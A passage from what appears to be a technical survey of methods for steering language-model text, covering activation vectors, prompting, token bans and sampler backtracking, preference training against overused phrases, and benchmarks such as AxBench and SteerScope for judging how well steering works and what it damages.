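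Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built the repair into the model in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. In each layer of their ParityTransformer, part of the computation receives the activation only through a bottleneck, which rewrites it as a few active features from a fixed list. If steering adds something that matches none of the strongest features, it doesn't reach that part of the layer.

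As steering strength increased, fluency declined more slowly in the ParityTransformer than in an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder, and the best score for the steered concept was about 0.23 compared with 0.18. The bottleneck is a plausible reason for these results, but the two models differ in other ways, and the vector can still pass through the attention mechanism, which has no bottleneck. The method can't be added to an existing model, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training a ParityTransformer costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary model of the same ability.

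### Let the prompt do part of the work

The easiest way to protect the text is to get the same effect with less strength. When Braun and colleagues also asked for the desired sentiment in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B's output changed as much at a strength of 0.5 as it did at about 1.5 with the vector alone. By the square law, a third of the strength causes about a ninth of the loss. Combining the prompt and the vector gave the strongest control of all the methods they tried, and the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths.

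For Mara's story, this means prompting the model to include thoughts of cooking, then raising the strength from zero until enough texts contain them. The strength has to be chosen with the prompt in place, because in one of the models, steering with the prompt produced worse summaries than steering alone at strengths above 1.

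## Compare steering with and against the model's preferences

A strength that works well in one direction may do nothing, or ruin the text, in the other. Suppose a chat model gives 90 percent of its stories a happy ending. Its favoured direction is toward happy endings, and its disfavoured direction is away from them. "Harder to steer" can then mean any of three things:

1. Less room is left. Happy endings can become at most 10 percentage points more common, but up to 90 points less common.
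2. The same push moves the model less.
3. The text becomes incoherent at a lower strength.

A direction can be harder in one of these ways and easier in another. Whether it is harder in the second way depends on the unit of measurement.

### Points and log-odds can disagree

Suppose that equally strong pushes in the two directions had these invented results:

| | Toward happy endings | Away from happy endings |
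|---|---|---|
| Happy endings before | 90% | 90% |
| Happy endings after | 97% | 80% |
| Change in percentage points | 7 | 10 |
| Share of the available room used | 70% | 11% |
| Change in log-odds | 1.28 | 0.81 |

Steering away from happy endings changed their share by more percentage points than steering toward them did. But steering toward them produced the larger change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of happy endings to other endings. The results differ because the same change in log-odds covers fewer percentage points when the share is near 0 or 100 percent than when it is near 50.

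A logit bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds at a position, so log-odds better measure how strongly a model responds to the bias. But percentage points are closer to what a reader would notice, and log-odds are very noisy when an outcome is very rare or very common. Even with a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count, going from one sad ending in 100 stories to none changes the log-odds by 1.1, while going from 50 to 51 changes them by 0.04.

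### Prompts that push a personality up or down

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that accounts for a model's starting point. They tested six small chat models, two each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, on 32 persona dimensions such as agreeableness and risk-seeking. Each dimension had statements for both directions, such as "It is important to be kind" and "I am cold and aloof" for agreeableness.

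The system prompt listed k statements from one direction as principles to follow. The researchers then asked the model whether it would say other statements from the same dimension. Some of these were positive and some negative, so a model that always answered yes would not look strongly inclined either way. From the answers, the researchers estimated a profile, a distribution over how likely the model is to answer in the positive direction.

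The steering capacity in a direction is the distance from the unsteered profile to the profile of a model that always answers in that direction. The steerability index measures how much of that distance the prompt removes:

$$S^{+}_k = \frac{W(b,\hat p_{+}) - W(p_k,\hat p_{+})}{W(\hat p_{+},\hat p_{-})}$$

Here b is the unsteered profile, p_k is the profile with k statements in the prompt, and p̂₊ and p̂₋ are the two extreme profiles. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The index for the negative direction swaps the signs. If each profile were a single number between 0 and 1, the index would be the change in the intended direction, so a move from 0.70 to 0.85 would score 0.15. A negative score means that the prompt moved the profile in the opposite direction from the one intended.

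Before any steering, Llama 3 8B scored above 0.9 on 13 of the 32 dimensions, including 0.978 for agreeableness. With one statement in the prompt, its scores moved by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative direction. Miehling and colleagues found the same tendency in the other models and concluded that models are generally easier to steer in the negative direction.

Most of that difference may arise because the model had less room to move up than down. Llama 3 8B's average starting score over the 32 dimensions was 0.75, which left about 0.25 above it and 0.75 below. One statement therefore moved the score through nearly nine-tenths of the room above and about three-quarters of the room below. This comparison is rough because the two averages do not cover exactly the same dimensions. But the index divides by the full range rather than by the room available, so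 a model that starts at 0.978 can hardly score above 0.02 in the positive direction, however easily it moves.

More statements usually steered a model further. The effect was larger in the more advanced models and levelled off after fewer statements, while in Phi-3-medium extra statements sometimes reduced it. All six models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions much better, so the experiment's design is more useful today than its numerical results.

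### The same cue in both directions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning. In the main task, called triage, a model chose which of two groups of people to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one trait, such as age or wealth. For each choice, the researchers compared a plain prompt, a prompt with a cue for one group, and a prompt with the same cue for the other. One of the seven kinds of cue was "It would make me really happy if you favored", followed by the group.

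They measured each shift in log-odds. In their worked example, a model saves the young 60 percent of the time. A cue for the young raises this to 80 percent, a shift of 0.98, and a cue for the old lowers it to 55 percent, a shift of 0.20. The asymmetry is the difference between the two shifts.

The choice of unit determines which wealth cue had the larger effect. On average, the models saved the rich 25 percent of the time without a cue, 15 percent with a cue for the poor, and 37 percent with a cue for the rich. The cue for the rich had the larger effect in percentage points (12 against 10), but the cue for the poor had the larger effect in log-odds calculated from these averages (0.64 against 0.57).

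In triage, models with a clear preference were generally easier to push further toward it. But many models without one were also easier to steer in one direction. In 44 percent of the cases where the unsteered choice was statistically indistinguishable from 50–50, steering had a significantly larger effect in one direction, and correcting for the large number of tests barely changed that figure. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning showed no preference between men and women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save women 99 percent of the time.

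The link between preference and direction reversed in two other sets of questions, one about social stereotypes and one about everyday dilemmas. When the stereotype questions asked which of two people had some negative trait, the models picked the poorer person 68 percent of the time. Cues toward that answer raised the share to 71 percent, and cues away from it lowered it to 49 percent. Across all three sets, the strength of a model's preference explained at most 17 percent of the variation in asymmetry. The baseline therefore shows how far a model's answers could move in each direction, but it is a poor predictor of how far a given attempt at steering will move them.

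Cues also sometimes backfired, shifting a triage model's choices in the opposite direction from the one intended. When the model had a clear preference, 26 percent of significant shifts were backfires if the cue opposed that preference, and 13 percent were if the cue supported it. Weak evidence, such as "I think I heard somewhere", backfired most often, while role-play and worked examples rarely did. Backfire rates varied even more between models. When the models answered without reasoning, 75 percent of the significant effects in GPT-5.2 were backfires, compared with 3 percent in DeepSeek V3.2.

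Blandfort and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that backfires often came with objections about fairness or discrimination, after which the model overcorrected. A request for cooking words gives a model no such reason to object, so this kind of backfire should be rarer in word steering. The result for examples probably transfers better to word steering. In triage, three examples of the wanted choice had the largest average effect of all the cues, and reasoning made them more effective. Examples are therefore worth trying before stronger arguments when steering against a model's habits.

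### Coherence fails sooner when a trait is amplified

Neither study measured whether the text stayed coherent, because the models gave only one-word answers. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured coherence in *Steering at the Source*. They built difference-of-means vectors for six traits, including evil, humour and passion, and added or subtracted them at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

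Strong enough steering reduced coherence in both directions. But coherence began to fall at a lower strength, and fell more steeply, when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. This happened for all six traits in both models. In Qwen, perplexity did not show this difference because it rose by similar amounts in both directions.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the collapse to pushing toward text unlike anything the model normally writes. That is plausible, but chat models seldom write like villains or comedians, so amplifying a trait nearly always meant pushing in the disfavoured direction. The experiment therefore cannot show whether amplification itself or the disfavoured direction caused the collapse. Testing a model that overuses words of joy would separate the two, because adding joy would be the favoured direction. The coherence score also required an absence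 of hallucinations, which by definition penalises hallucination, one of the six traits.

The baseline is probably part of the explanation, because keeping a rare theme out of every text takes a far smaller shift than putting it into every text, and the reverse is true of a common theme. *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which tested five directions found by breaking down a model's training gradients, fits this account. All five could suppress their behaviour almost completely, but only two, for bullet points and code, could make it much more common. One explanation in the paper is that the model already showed some of the behaviours about as often as it could.

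However, suppression is not always safe. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared suppressing several features together with pushes of the same length in random directions. Joint suppression filled 7 of 72 outputs with numeric placeholders, while the random pushes did so in 6 of 2,400. The contrast was larger for a recipe prompt, at 4 of 12 against 2 of 400. Most of the recipes checked after random pushes still had their structure and ingredients. Pushes of equal length can thus do very different amounts of damage, so a single length limit for every vector isn't enough.

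The damage also depends on where in the model the steering is applied. Izawa and colleagues traced the six traits largely to three attention heads in one layer. An attention head is one of the parallel parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They then steered only those heads and compared methods by the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, while adding the vector to the whole activation after the layer reached 17.8. Steering the heads was best in 20 of 24 comparisons. These heads control style, and nobody has shown that a subject such as cooking has a similar set.

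If steering against the model's preferences soon makes the text incoherent, prompting is the natural alternative. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared activation steering with prompting across five categories of behaviour. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and the steered text was also much less relevant to the topic.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can still push individual texts in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested steering on 36 behaviours in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using questions with two possible answers. For about a third of the questions, steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour. Building the vectors from seven different prompt formats did not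 solve the problem.

A proof in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) helps explain this. Among all fixed vectors, the difference of means brings the activations of the unwanted examples closest to those of the wanted ones in average squared distance, but this guarantees nothing about any single example. Suppose the right change along some direction is 3 for one prompt, 2 for a second and −1 for a third. The average is about 1.3, so the vector pushes the third prompt the wrong way.

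Im and Li also tested the same vectors with negative multipliers. They chose the best strength for each sign separately, from 0.5 to 3 and from −0.5 to −3. The difference of means was the best of four kinds of vector in both directions. A fair comparison of directions needs a separate choice of strength for each. If a user finds the best strength for adding cooking words and then reverses its sign to remove them, any difference may come from the choice of strength and not from the model.

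Averages over prompts can hide such reversals, where steering makes the chosen words less common. If a vector makes cooking words more common in stories set in kitchens but less common in stories set at stations, the average may still show an increase. Generating several texts from each prompt, with and without steering, makes it possible to count the prompts for which steering lowers the share of texts with cooking words.

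### From traits to words

Most of this evidence concerns traits and choices between two options, which differ from word groups. A trait such as agreeableness has an opposite, while the opposite of cooking is every other subject. The model can therefore avoid cooking words by writing about anything else, but it can add them only where they fit. The arithmetic of room and log-odds applies unchanged to words, as does the advice to test both directions. The measured asymmetries do not apply unchanged, because they varied with the model and the type of question even within these studies.

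Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, worked directly with words, using a large collection of human associations in which people give the first words they think of after a cue. After "red", British participants tend to think of "anger", from "seeing red", while Australians more often think of "bureaucracy", from "red tape". For each cue, the researchers ranked candidate words by the probability a model gave them and measured how many of the human answers were in the top 20, giving more weight to common answers.

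Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both matched American associations best, then British, then Australian and New Zealand, then Chinese. Dai and colleagues next tried a prompt that named the culture. They also trained a version that extends LM-Steer with a separate learned matrix for each culture and fine-tunes the model on human associations. The table shows the scores for the most and least favoured cultures.

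| | Llama, American | Llama, Chinese | Qwen, American | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 42.5 | 24.0 | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| Prompt that names the culture | 61.0 | 29.8 | 50.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained steering | 80.1 | 33.5 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

Both methods improved Llama's score much less on Chinese associations than on American ones, even though it had more room to improve on the Chinese ones. In Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company, both methods raised the Chinese score at least about as much as the American one. A likely reason for Llama's smaller gains is that it had learned less about Chinese associations. If so, Llama lacked knowledge as well as preferring American words, and stronger steering would not fix that. The same could happen with a specialised vocabulary, such as the terms of a regional cuisine.

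### Ask the model to leave words out

Removing an overused word means steering against a strong preference of the model. The simplest method is an instruction such as "do not use the word soup", but this puts the word into the prompt, and people have long suspected that such instructions backfire.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,500 questions that have a natural one-word answer. The instruction forbade that answer, as in asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the word without the instruction, and then drew 16 answers to each question with it. The chance that an answer still contained the word was roughly

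$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

This gives 5 percent for a word the model would almost never use, 17 percent at a P₀ of 0.5, and 45 percent for a word it would nearly always use.

The instruction sometimes backfired, raising the forbidden word's probability in 27 percent of the cases where the model's top answer broke the rule and in 13 percent of those where it did not. Most failures, however, happened because the push against the word in the last six of the model's 28 layers was too weak to overcome the push toward it. The model gave as much attention to the forbidden word when it obeyed as when it failed.

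For words with a P₀ below 0.2, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.02 on average in 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 on average in 62 failures, so it did not reduce the probability overall. For words with a P₀ of 0.8 or more, it reduced the probability by 0.56 on average across successes and failures. It therefore makes sense to forbid words that the model overuses, as OpenAI did with goblins, but not to add a long list of words that it might use. Both results come from a harsher test than ordinary writing, where a forbidden word like "soup" has many good substitutes, unlike an answer such as "Paris".

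In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied whether telling a model "do not mention" a word can backfire by making that word more likely. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. After the instruction, they inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the word's probability. It was higher than their reference level in most of the models, especially when the inserted text was on a related subject. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

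This result is weakened by its reference level, which was the word's probability after the longest inserted texts rather than after a prompt that never named the word. Models tend to assign a higher probability to any recently mentioned word, even if the mention was a prohibition. Several of the nine models had also not been trained to follow instructions. The safest wording describes what to write instead, such as "give the characters plain, common names".

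### Ban tokens, or go back and try again

A program can ban a token by subtracting a large number from its logit, but this has the same problem as a positive bias when a word spans several tokens. In an example from Paech and colleagues, if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" to block "catatonic" also blocks the word "cat".

Story quality falls as more patterns are banned. When GPT-5 judged stories written by Gemma-3-12b, the unsteered stories scored 67.8 out of 100 for quality. Banning 8,000 patterns with a bias of −100 lowered the score to 28 and filled the stories with repetition, misspellings and broken grammar.

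Their alternative, the Antislop Sampler, lets the model write until a whole banned word or phrase has appeared. It then returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability at that one position, and draws again. "Cat" stays available everywhere else. The new probability, before rescaling, is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. In terms of logits, this subtracts about 23s. A second filter excludes any candidate whose probability is too small a fraction of the top candidate's, so the replacement has to be a reasonable one.

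A ban with a low s still allows a banned word when no alternative is nearly as likely. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the ban lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", below the filter's limit of a tenth, so the program keeps "Tapestry" and ignores the ban at that position. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed 90 percent of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

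With a full ban, the sampler removed every listed pattern, and the judge scored the stories slightly higher than the unsteered ones. The sampler also works on sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y", which a ban on single tokens could not target. However, going back so often reduced output speed by 69 percent with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000. The slowdown would be far smaller for a writer who wants to remove twenty phrases.

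### Train the words out

Training avoids that overhead, but it has to make the model's most preferred tokens less likely, and large changes to those tokens can damage the rest of its output. Paech and colleagues designed final token preference optimisation (FTPO) for this problem. Each time the sampler backtracks, it records the text so far, the first token of the banned phrase, and several acceptable replacements. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the replacements "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

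For a replacement c, let Δ_c be its logit minus the logit of the rejected token. Training minimises a weighted average of

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)$$

over the replacements, where m is a chosen margin. The weight of a replacement shrinks as its lead approaches m and is zero from then on, so training stops pushing once "Nadia" is far enough ahead of "Elara". Two penalties limit the side effects. One allows the logits of the rejected token and the replacements to move freely up to a point, and the other holds every other logit close to its original value.

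The researchers compared this with direct preference optimisation on Gemma-3-12b, using the same token pairs. They scored longer stories separately, over about 30,000 tokens.

| Method | Patterns listed | Patterns removed | Quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | | | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
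| Direct preference optimisation | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed at least as many patterns and did much less harm, most clearly in the long stories, where repetition can build up. The limits on training explain much of this result. Without the margin that switches training off, FTPO removed 98 percent of the patterns in a separate test, but quality fell to 19.6. With a much stronger penalty on the target tokens' logits, quality was 69.7, but FTPO removed only 56 percent of the patterns. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to damage, so the researchers trained only its output layer and removed 66 percent of the patterns.

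A high removal rate can still leave a phrase far too common. Removing 90 percent of Gemma-3-12b's uses of "heart hammered ribs" would leave the phrase at about 119 times the human rate. Completely banning the "It's not X, it's Y" pattern, which some models used about six times as often as people do, would make it rarer than in human writing. Each phrase therefore needs its own ban strength.

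## Judge whether the steering worked

Every method so far can put cooking words into Mara's story or keep them out. A fair test has to measure how often each method succeeds and what else it changes. Someone who tries a method at only one strength on a few prompts can easily overestimate how well it works.

### Set up the comparison

A test for cooking words could run as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts like those the model will get in use, and split them at random into a tuning set and a test set.
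2. Choose the layer, strength and wording on the tuning set.
3. On the test set, generate texts from the unsteered model.
4. Do the same with a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and strengths.
5. Do the same with a well-written prompt and no other intervention.
6. Steer at several strengths, from too weak to notice to clearly too strong, both toward the theme and away from it.
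7. For each method, plot how much of the theme the texts contain against how much everything else got worse.

Separate test prompts matter because chance alone makes the best of many settings look good. Suppose 14 strengths all work equally well and each measured score has a random error of about 0.1. The highest of the 14 scores will then be about 0.17 too high on average. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, avoided this by choosing among 14 strengths on half of the prompts for each concept and scoring the winner on the other half. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) added a safeguard during tuning for most of its methods by discarding any vector that changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions by more than a set KL divergence.

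Steering with a random direction shows how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made a random direction by shuffling the labels on their example texts before computing a difference of means. In the larger of their two models, it raised the presence of the target concept by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 2. Two published methods, AUSteer and Spherical Steering, raised it by no more.

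Steering in both directions can also show whether a side effect depends on the vector's direction or would follow from any small push. Some weak vectors slightly improved the smaller model's results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Yang and colleagues reversed those vectors, the gains vanished or turned into losses, so the gains depended on the direction.

The number of texts limits how small a difference the test can detect. With 100 texts per condition and shares near 50 percent, two conditions must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With 400 texts, about 7 points are enough. Using the same prompts in every condition usually reduces the required difference further.

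Step 7 requires a curve because single points often can't be ranked. Suppose one method gets cooking into 60 percent of stories and ruins 5 percent, while another gets it into 80 percent and ruins 15 percent. Neither is clearly better from these points alone. The curve might show that the first method ruins only 10 percent at a strength high enough to reach 80 percent, which would make it better at that level.

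### What each measure misses

No single measure can supply both axes of the plot. Each has at least one failure that it doesn't register:

| Measure | What it detects | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Target words | "Simmer simmer simmer", or detectives who grill a suspect |
| Classifier | A theme, even without listed words | Nonsense made of typical words |
| Perplexity | Broken grammar and odd word choices | Repetition, which lowers it |
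| Repetition within a text | Loops | The same fluent sentence in every text |
| Diversity across texts | Near-identical texts | Varied texts that all ignore the prompt |
| Similarity to unsteered text | A change of subject | Faults that the unsteered text shares |
| Model judge | Whether a text fits the prompt and the theme | Exaggeration that makes the theme easy to spot |
| Human reading | Most faults in a single text | A phrase that is slightly too common across thousands of texts |

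Steered text can change topic and still pass several of these checks. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense, which should not change a sentence's topic. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for any sentence, 94 percent of its outputs had the intended tense and passed checks for missing verbs and repetition. Perplexity rose little in most of their tests.

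But the steered sentences were often about a different topic. When asked for a single sentence, the unsteered model described the sun setting over the ocean. When steered toward the present tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old woman who had been a vegetarian for ten years. Steering toward the future tense changed a sentence about sunshine to "I'm going to the store to buy some milk."

Klerings and colleagues detected these shifts with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using another model's activations. The average similarity between steered and unsteered output was 0.56 for free sentences and 0.69 when the model had to repeat a given sentence. They used greedy decoding, so every difference came from the steering. With random sampling, two unsteered texts from the same prompt also differ, so their similarity is the right baseline. Steering toward cooking words is meant to lower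 the similarity somewhat, because a story that mentions soup differs from one that doesn't.

Model judges are flexible and cheap, but what they assess depends on their instructions. *AxBench* and Yang and colleagues both used GPT-4o-mini to rate each text from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the text relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The instructions tell the judge to disregard coherence for the first two ratings, and to disregard coherence with any broader context when rating fluency. A story in which Mara boards her train in one sentence and is still waiting for it in the next could therefore earn full marks. For anything longer than a few sentences, the judge also needs to rate whether each part follows from what came before.

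Judges also make plain mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found several texts that clearly matched the target concept but still scored 0 for it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, suspect that their judge may have erred in the other direction by rewarding caricature over subtle, realistic expression of a trait.

In *AxBench*, five people each scored 30 steered texts, and their scores agreed only moderately. The correlation between one person's scores and another's was 0.57, about the same as the 0.58 between the judge model's scores and people's. Reading a few dozen texts from each condition, mixed together and without labels, is still worthwhile because a reader will quickly notice changes in the story, such as Mara leaving her bench.

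### Combine the scores without hiding a failure

*AxBench* combines the three ratings, for concept, relevance and fluency, with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{relevance}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5, while their ordinary average is 1.67. If any rating is zero, the score is defined as zero. The soup text at the start of this report might get 2 for concept, 1 for relevance and 0 for fluency. Its ordinary average would be 1, the same as for a text rated 1 on all three, but its harmonic mean would be 0.

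The harmonic mean has to be calculated for each text before averaging over texts. Suppose half of the texts mention cooking but are gibberish, with ratings of 2, 2 and 0, and the other half are good stories that don't mention cooking, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. The average ratings are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, although every text scores zero.

A text can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.9 means that between 45 and 90 percent of the texts scored above zero. The average can't show which rating caused the zeros, so the three ratings should appear beside it. It also doesn't measure how much steering harmed the text, because an unsteered model that never mentions cooking scores zero too. A story with one cooking word may get the same concept rating as a story with ten, so the score doesn't replace a word count.

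### AxBench: prompts ahead of vectors

Before *AxBench*, published in January 2025, most tests of steering covered few methods and few targets. Wu and colleagues tested steering on 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They built or trained each method on up to 144 example texts per concept, then had the models answer ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The table averages the combined score, from 0 to 2, over the two layers.

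| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations at four layers) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved greatly with model size, but the steering vectors did not. With every vector method, the text became steadily less relevant to the instruction as steering strength rose. The difference of means had the highest average score in a separate test of detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that detects cooking very well can therefore still be poor at steering a model to write about it.

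Sparse autoencoder features scored low partly because they were badly chosen and labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then scored about as high as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still lower than prompting. Prompting scores improved too, possibly because the new labels were simpler.

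### SteerScope: count more of the side effects

The *AxBench* score covers only two kinds of side effect. SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses 15 measures. One is target expression, the judge's concept rating. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the following of checkable instructions
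- truthfulness, and two kinds of social bias
- how often the model answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much of it remains with fewer training examples, and how much it depends on the choice of examples.

They compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt and two kinds of further training, on the same two Gemma-2 models. They tested most methods on 500 concepts, with a subset of 50 for the resource-intensive tests, and full fine-tuning on 20. They expressed each side effect as a loss relative to the unsteered model, divided it by the measure's full range, and averaged the eleven losses. An average of 0.10 means the measures got worse by a tenth of their range on average.

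In both models, no activation method achieved higher target expression than the prompt without also having a larger average side effect. The most competitive activation method was A-PSR, which learns directions at every layer and varies the strength from token to token. It raised expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

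A separate run with English instructions and 50 concepts shows the trade in more detail. These are changes from unsteered Gemma-2-9B, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| One fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
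| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A-PSR has a better combined score than both prompts, but it loses five times as much relevance and more than twice as much fluency as the prompt written for each concept. The two prompts differ from each other almost as much. The fixed prompt tells the model to use the concept "even if it is not related to the question", and the model did so. The prompt written for each concept also allows the concept to appear out of context, so a request for cooking words "where they fit" might harm the text less than either prompt.

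To check whether the result depended on giving all eleven side effects equal weight, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no method beat the prompt on both expression and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, this fell to 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two of the measures might therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

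The claim also means only that no method was better on both counts. A method could still express the concept more strongly while making the text less coherent, as A-PSR does.

It also needs training examples, which the prompt does not. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, its gain in the combined score was lower than the prompt's in both models (0.63 against 0.79, and 0.91 against 1.06). The difference of means kept much more of its effect with fewer examples, but that effect was small to begin with. In general, methods that learn from the model's output made better trade-offs than those that only average activations or pick out features.

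### Instructions in other languages

Yang and colleagues then gave the models matching instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while keeping the vectors and strengths they had chosen in English. Expression of the target usually held up better than the relevance and fluency of the text. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means raised expression by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency.

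Prompting kept all of its gain in the combined score in the smaller model and 95 percent in the larger. A-PSR kept 92 and 96 percent. The difference of means kept 46 percent in the smaller model but 88 percent in the larger, so a larger model seems to help this method. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same word are alike across languages, which is consistent with these results because it concerns the target and not the quality of the text. Anyone steering French stories with an English vector should measure fluency in French.

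SteerScope has clear limits. It tested two small models from 2024, and all the methods that act at a single layer used layer 20. The judged texts were at most 128 tokens long, too short to show much of the drift that ruins a story. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which has the blind spots described above. Yang and colleagues also chose each method's fixed strength on the same prompts used for scoring. That could inflate the scores only of methods with an adjustable strength, so it doesn't explain why prompting did well. Newer models follow instructions much better, which would probably widen prompting's lead.

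### Whether the target is a trait or a topic

Steering falls further behind prompting on some targets than on others. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and steering also caused the large loss of coherence already described. Coherence fell toward zero at the highest steering strengths, so if the averages include those settings, they overstate the damage at a sensible strength.

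Their scores for the target itself, out of 100, separate the categories more usefully:

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can shift a general tendency but can't supply knowledge. Writing as a pirate requires a particular vocabulary, and writing as Marie Curie requires details of her life. A joyful tone is probably closer to the first row of the table, and a vocabulary of cooking terms to the third.

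In the same study, the size of the gap between examples with and without a behaviour had almost no correlation with the success of steering (−0.045), so steering still needs to be tested when the gap is large. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that steering works better when the differences within pairs point the same way, because a gap's size is separate from the consistency of its direction.

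Side effects are just as hard to predict from the vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. Similarity between two vectors explained at most 23 percent of the effects. The effects were often lopsided, so that steering one behaviour strengthened a second while steering the second weakened the first. For two themes such as cooking and joy, the test therefore has to measure how steering toward each theme affects the other. The paper also presents a method for forecasting side effects before steering, which could help a practitioner decide which ones to measure.

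### Prompts have side effects too

Prompting should also be compared with an unsteered control. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named some of these properties to change, and the others were supposed to stay the same.

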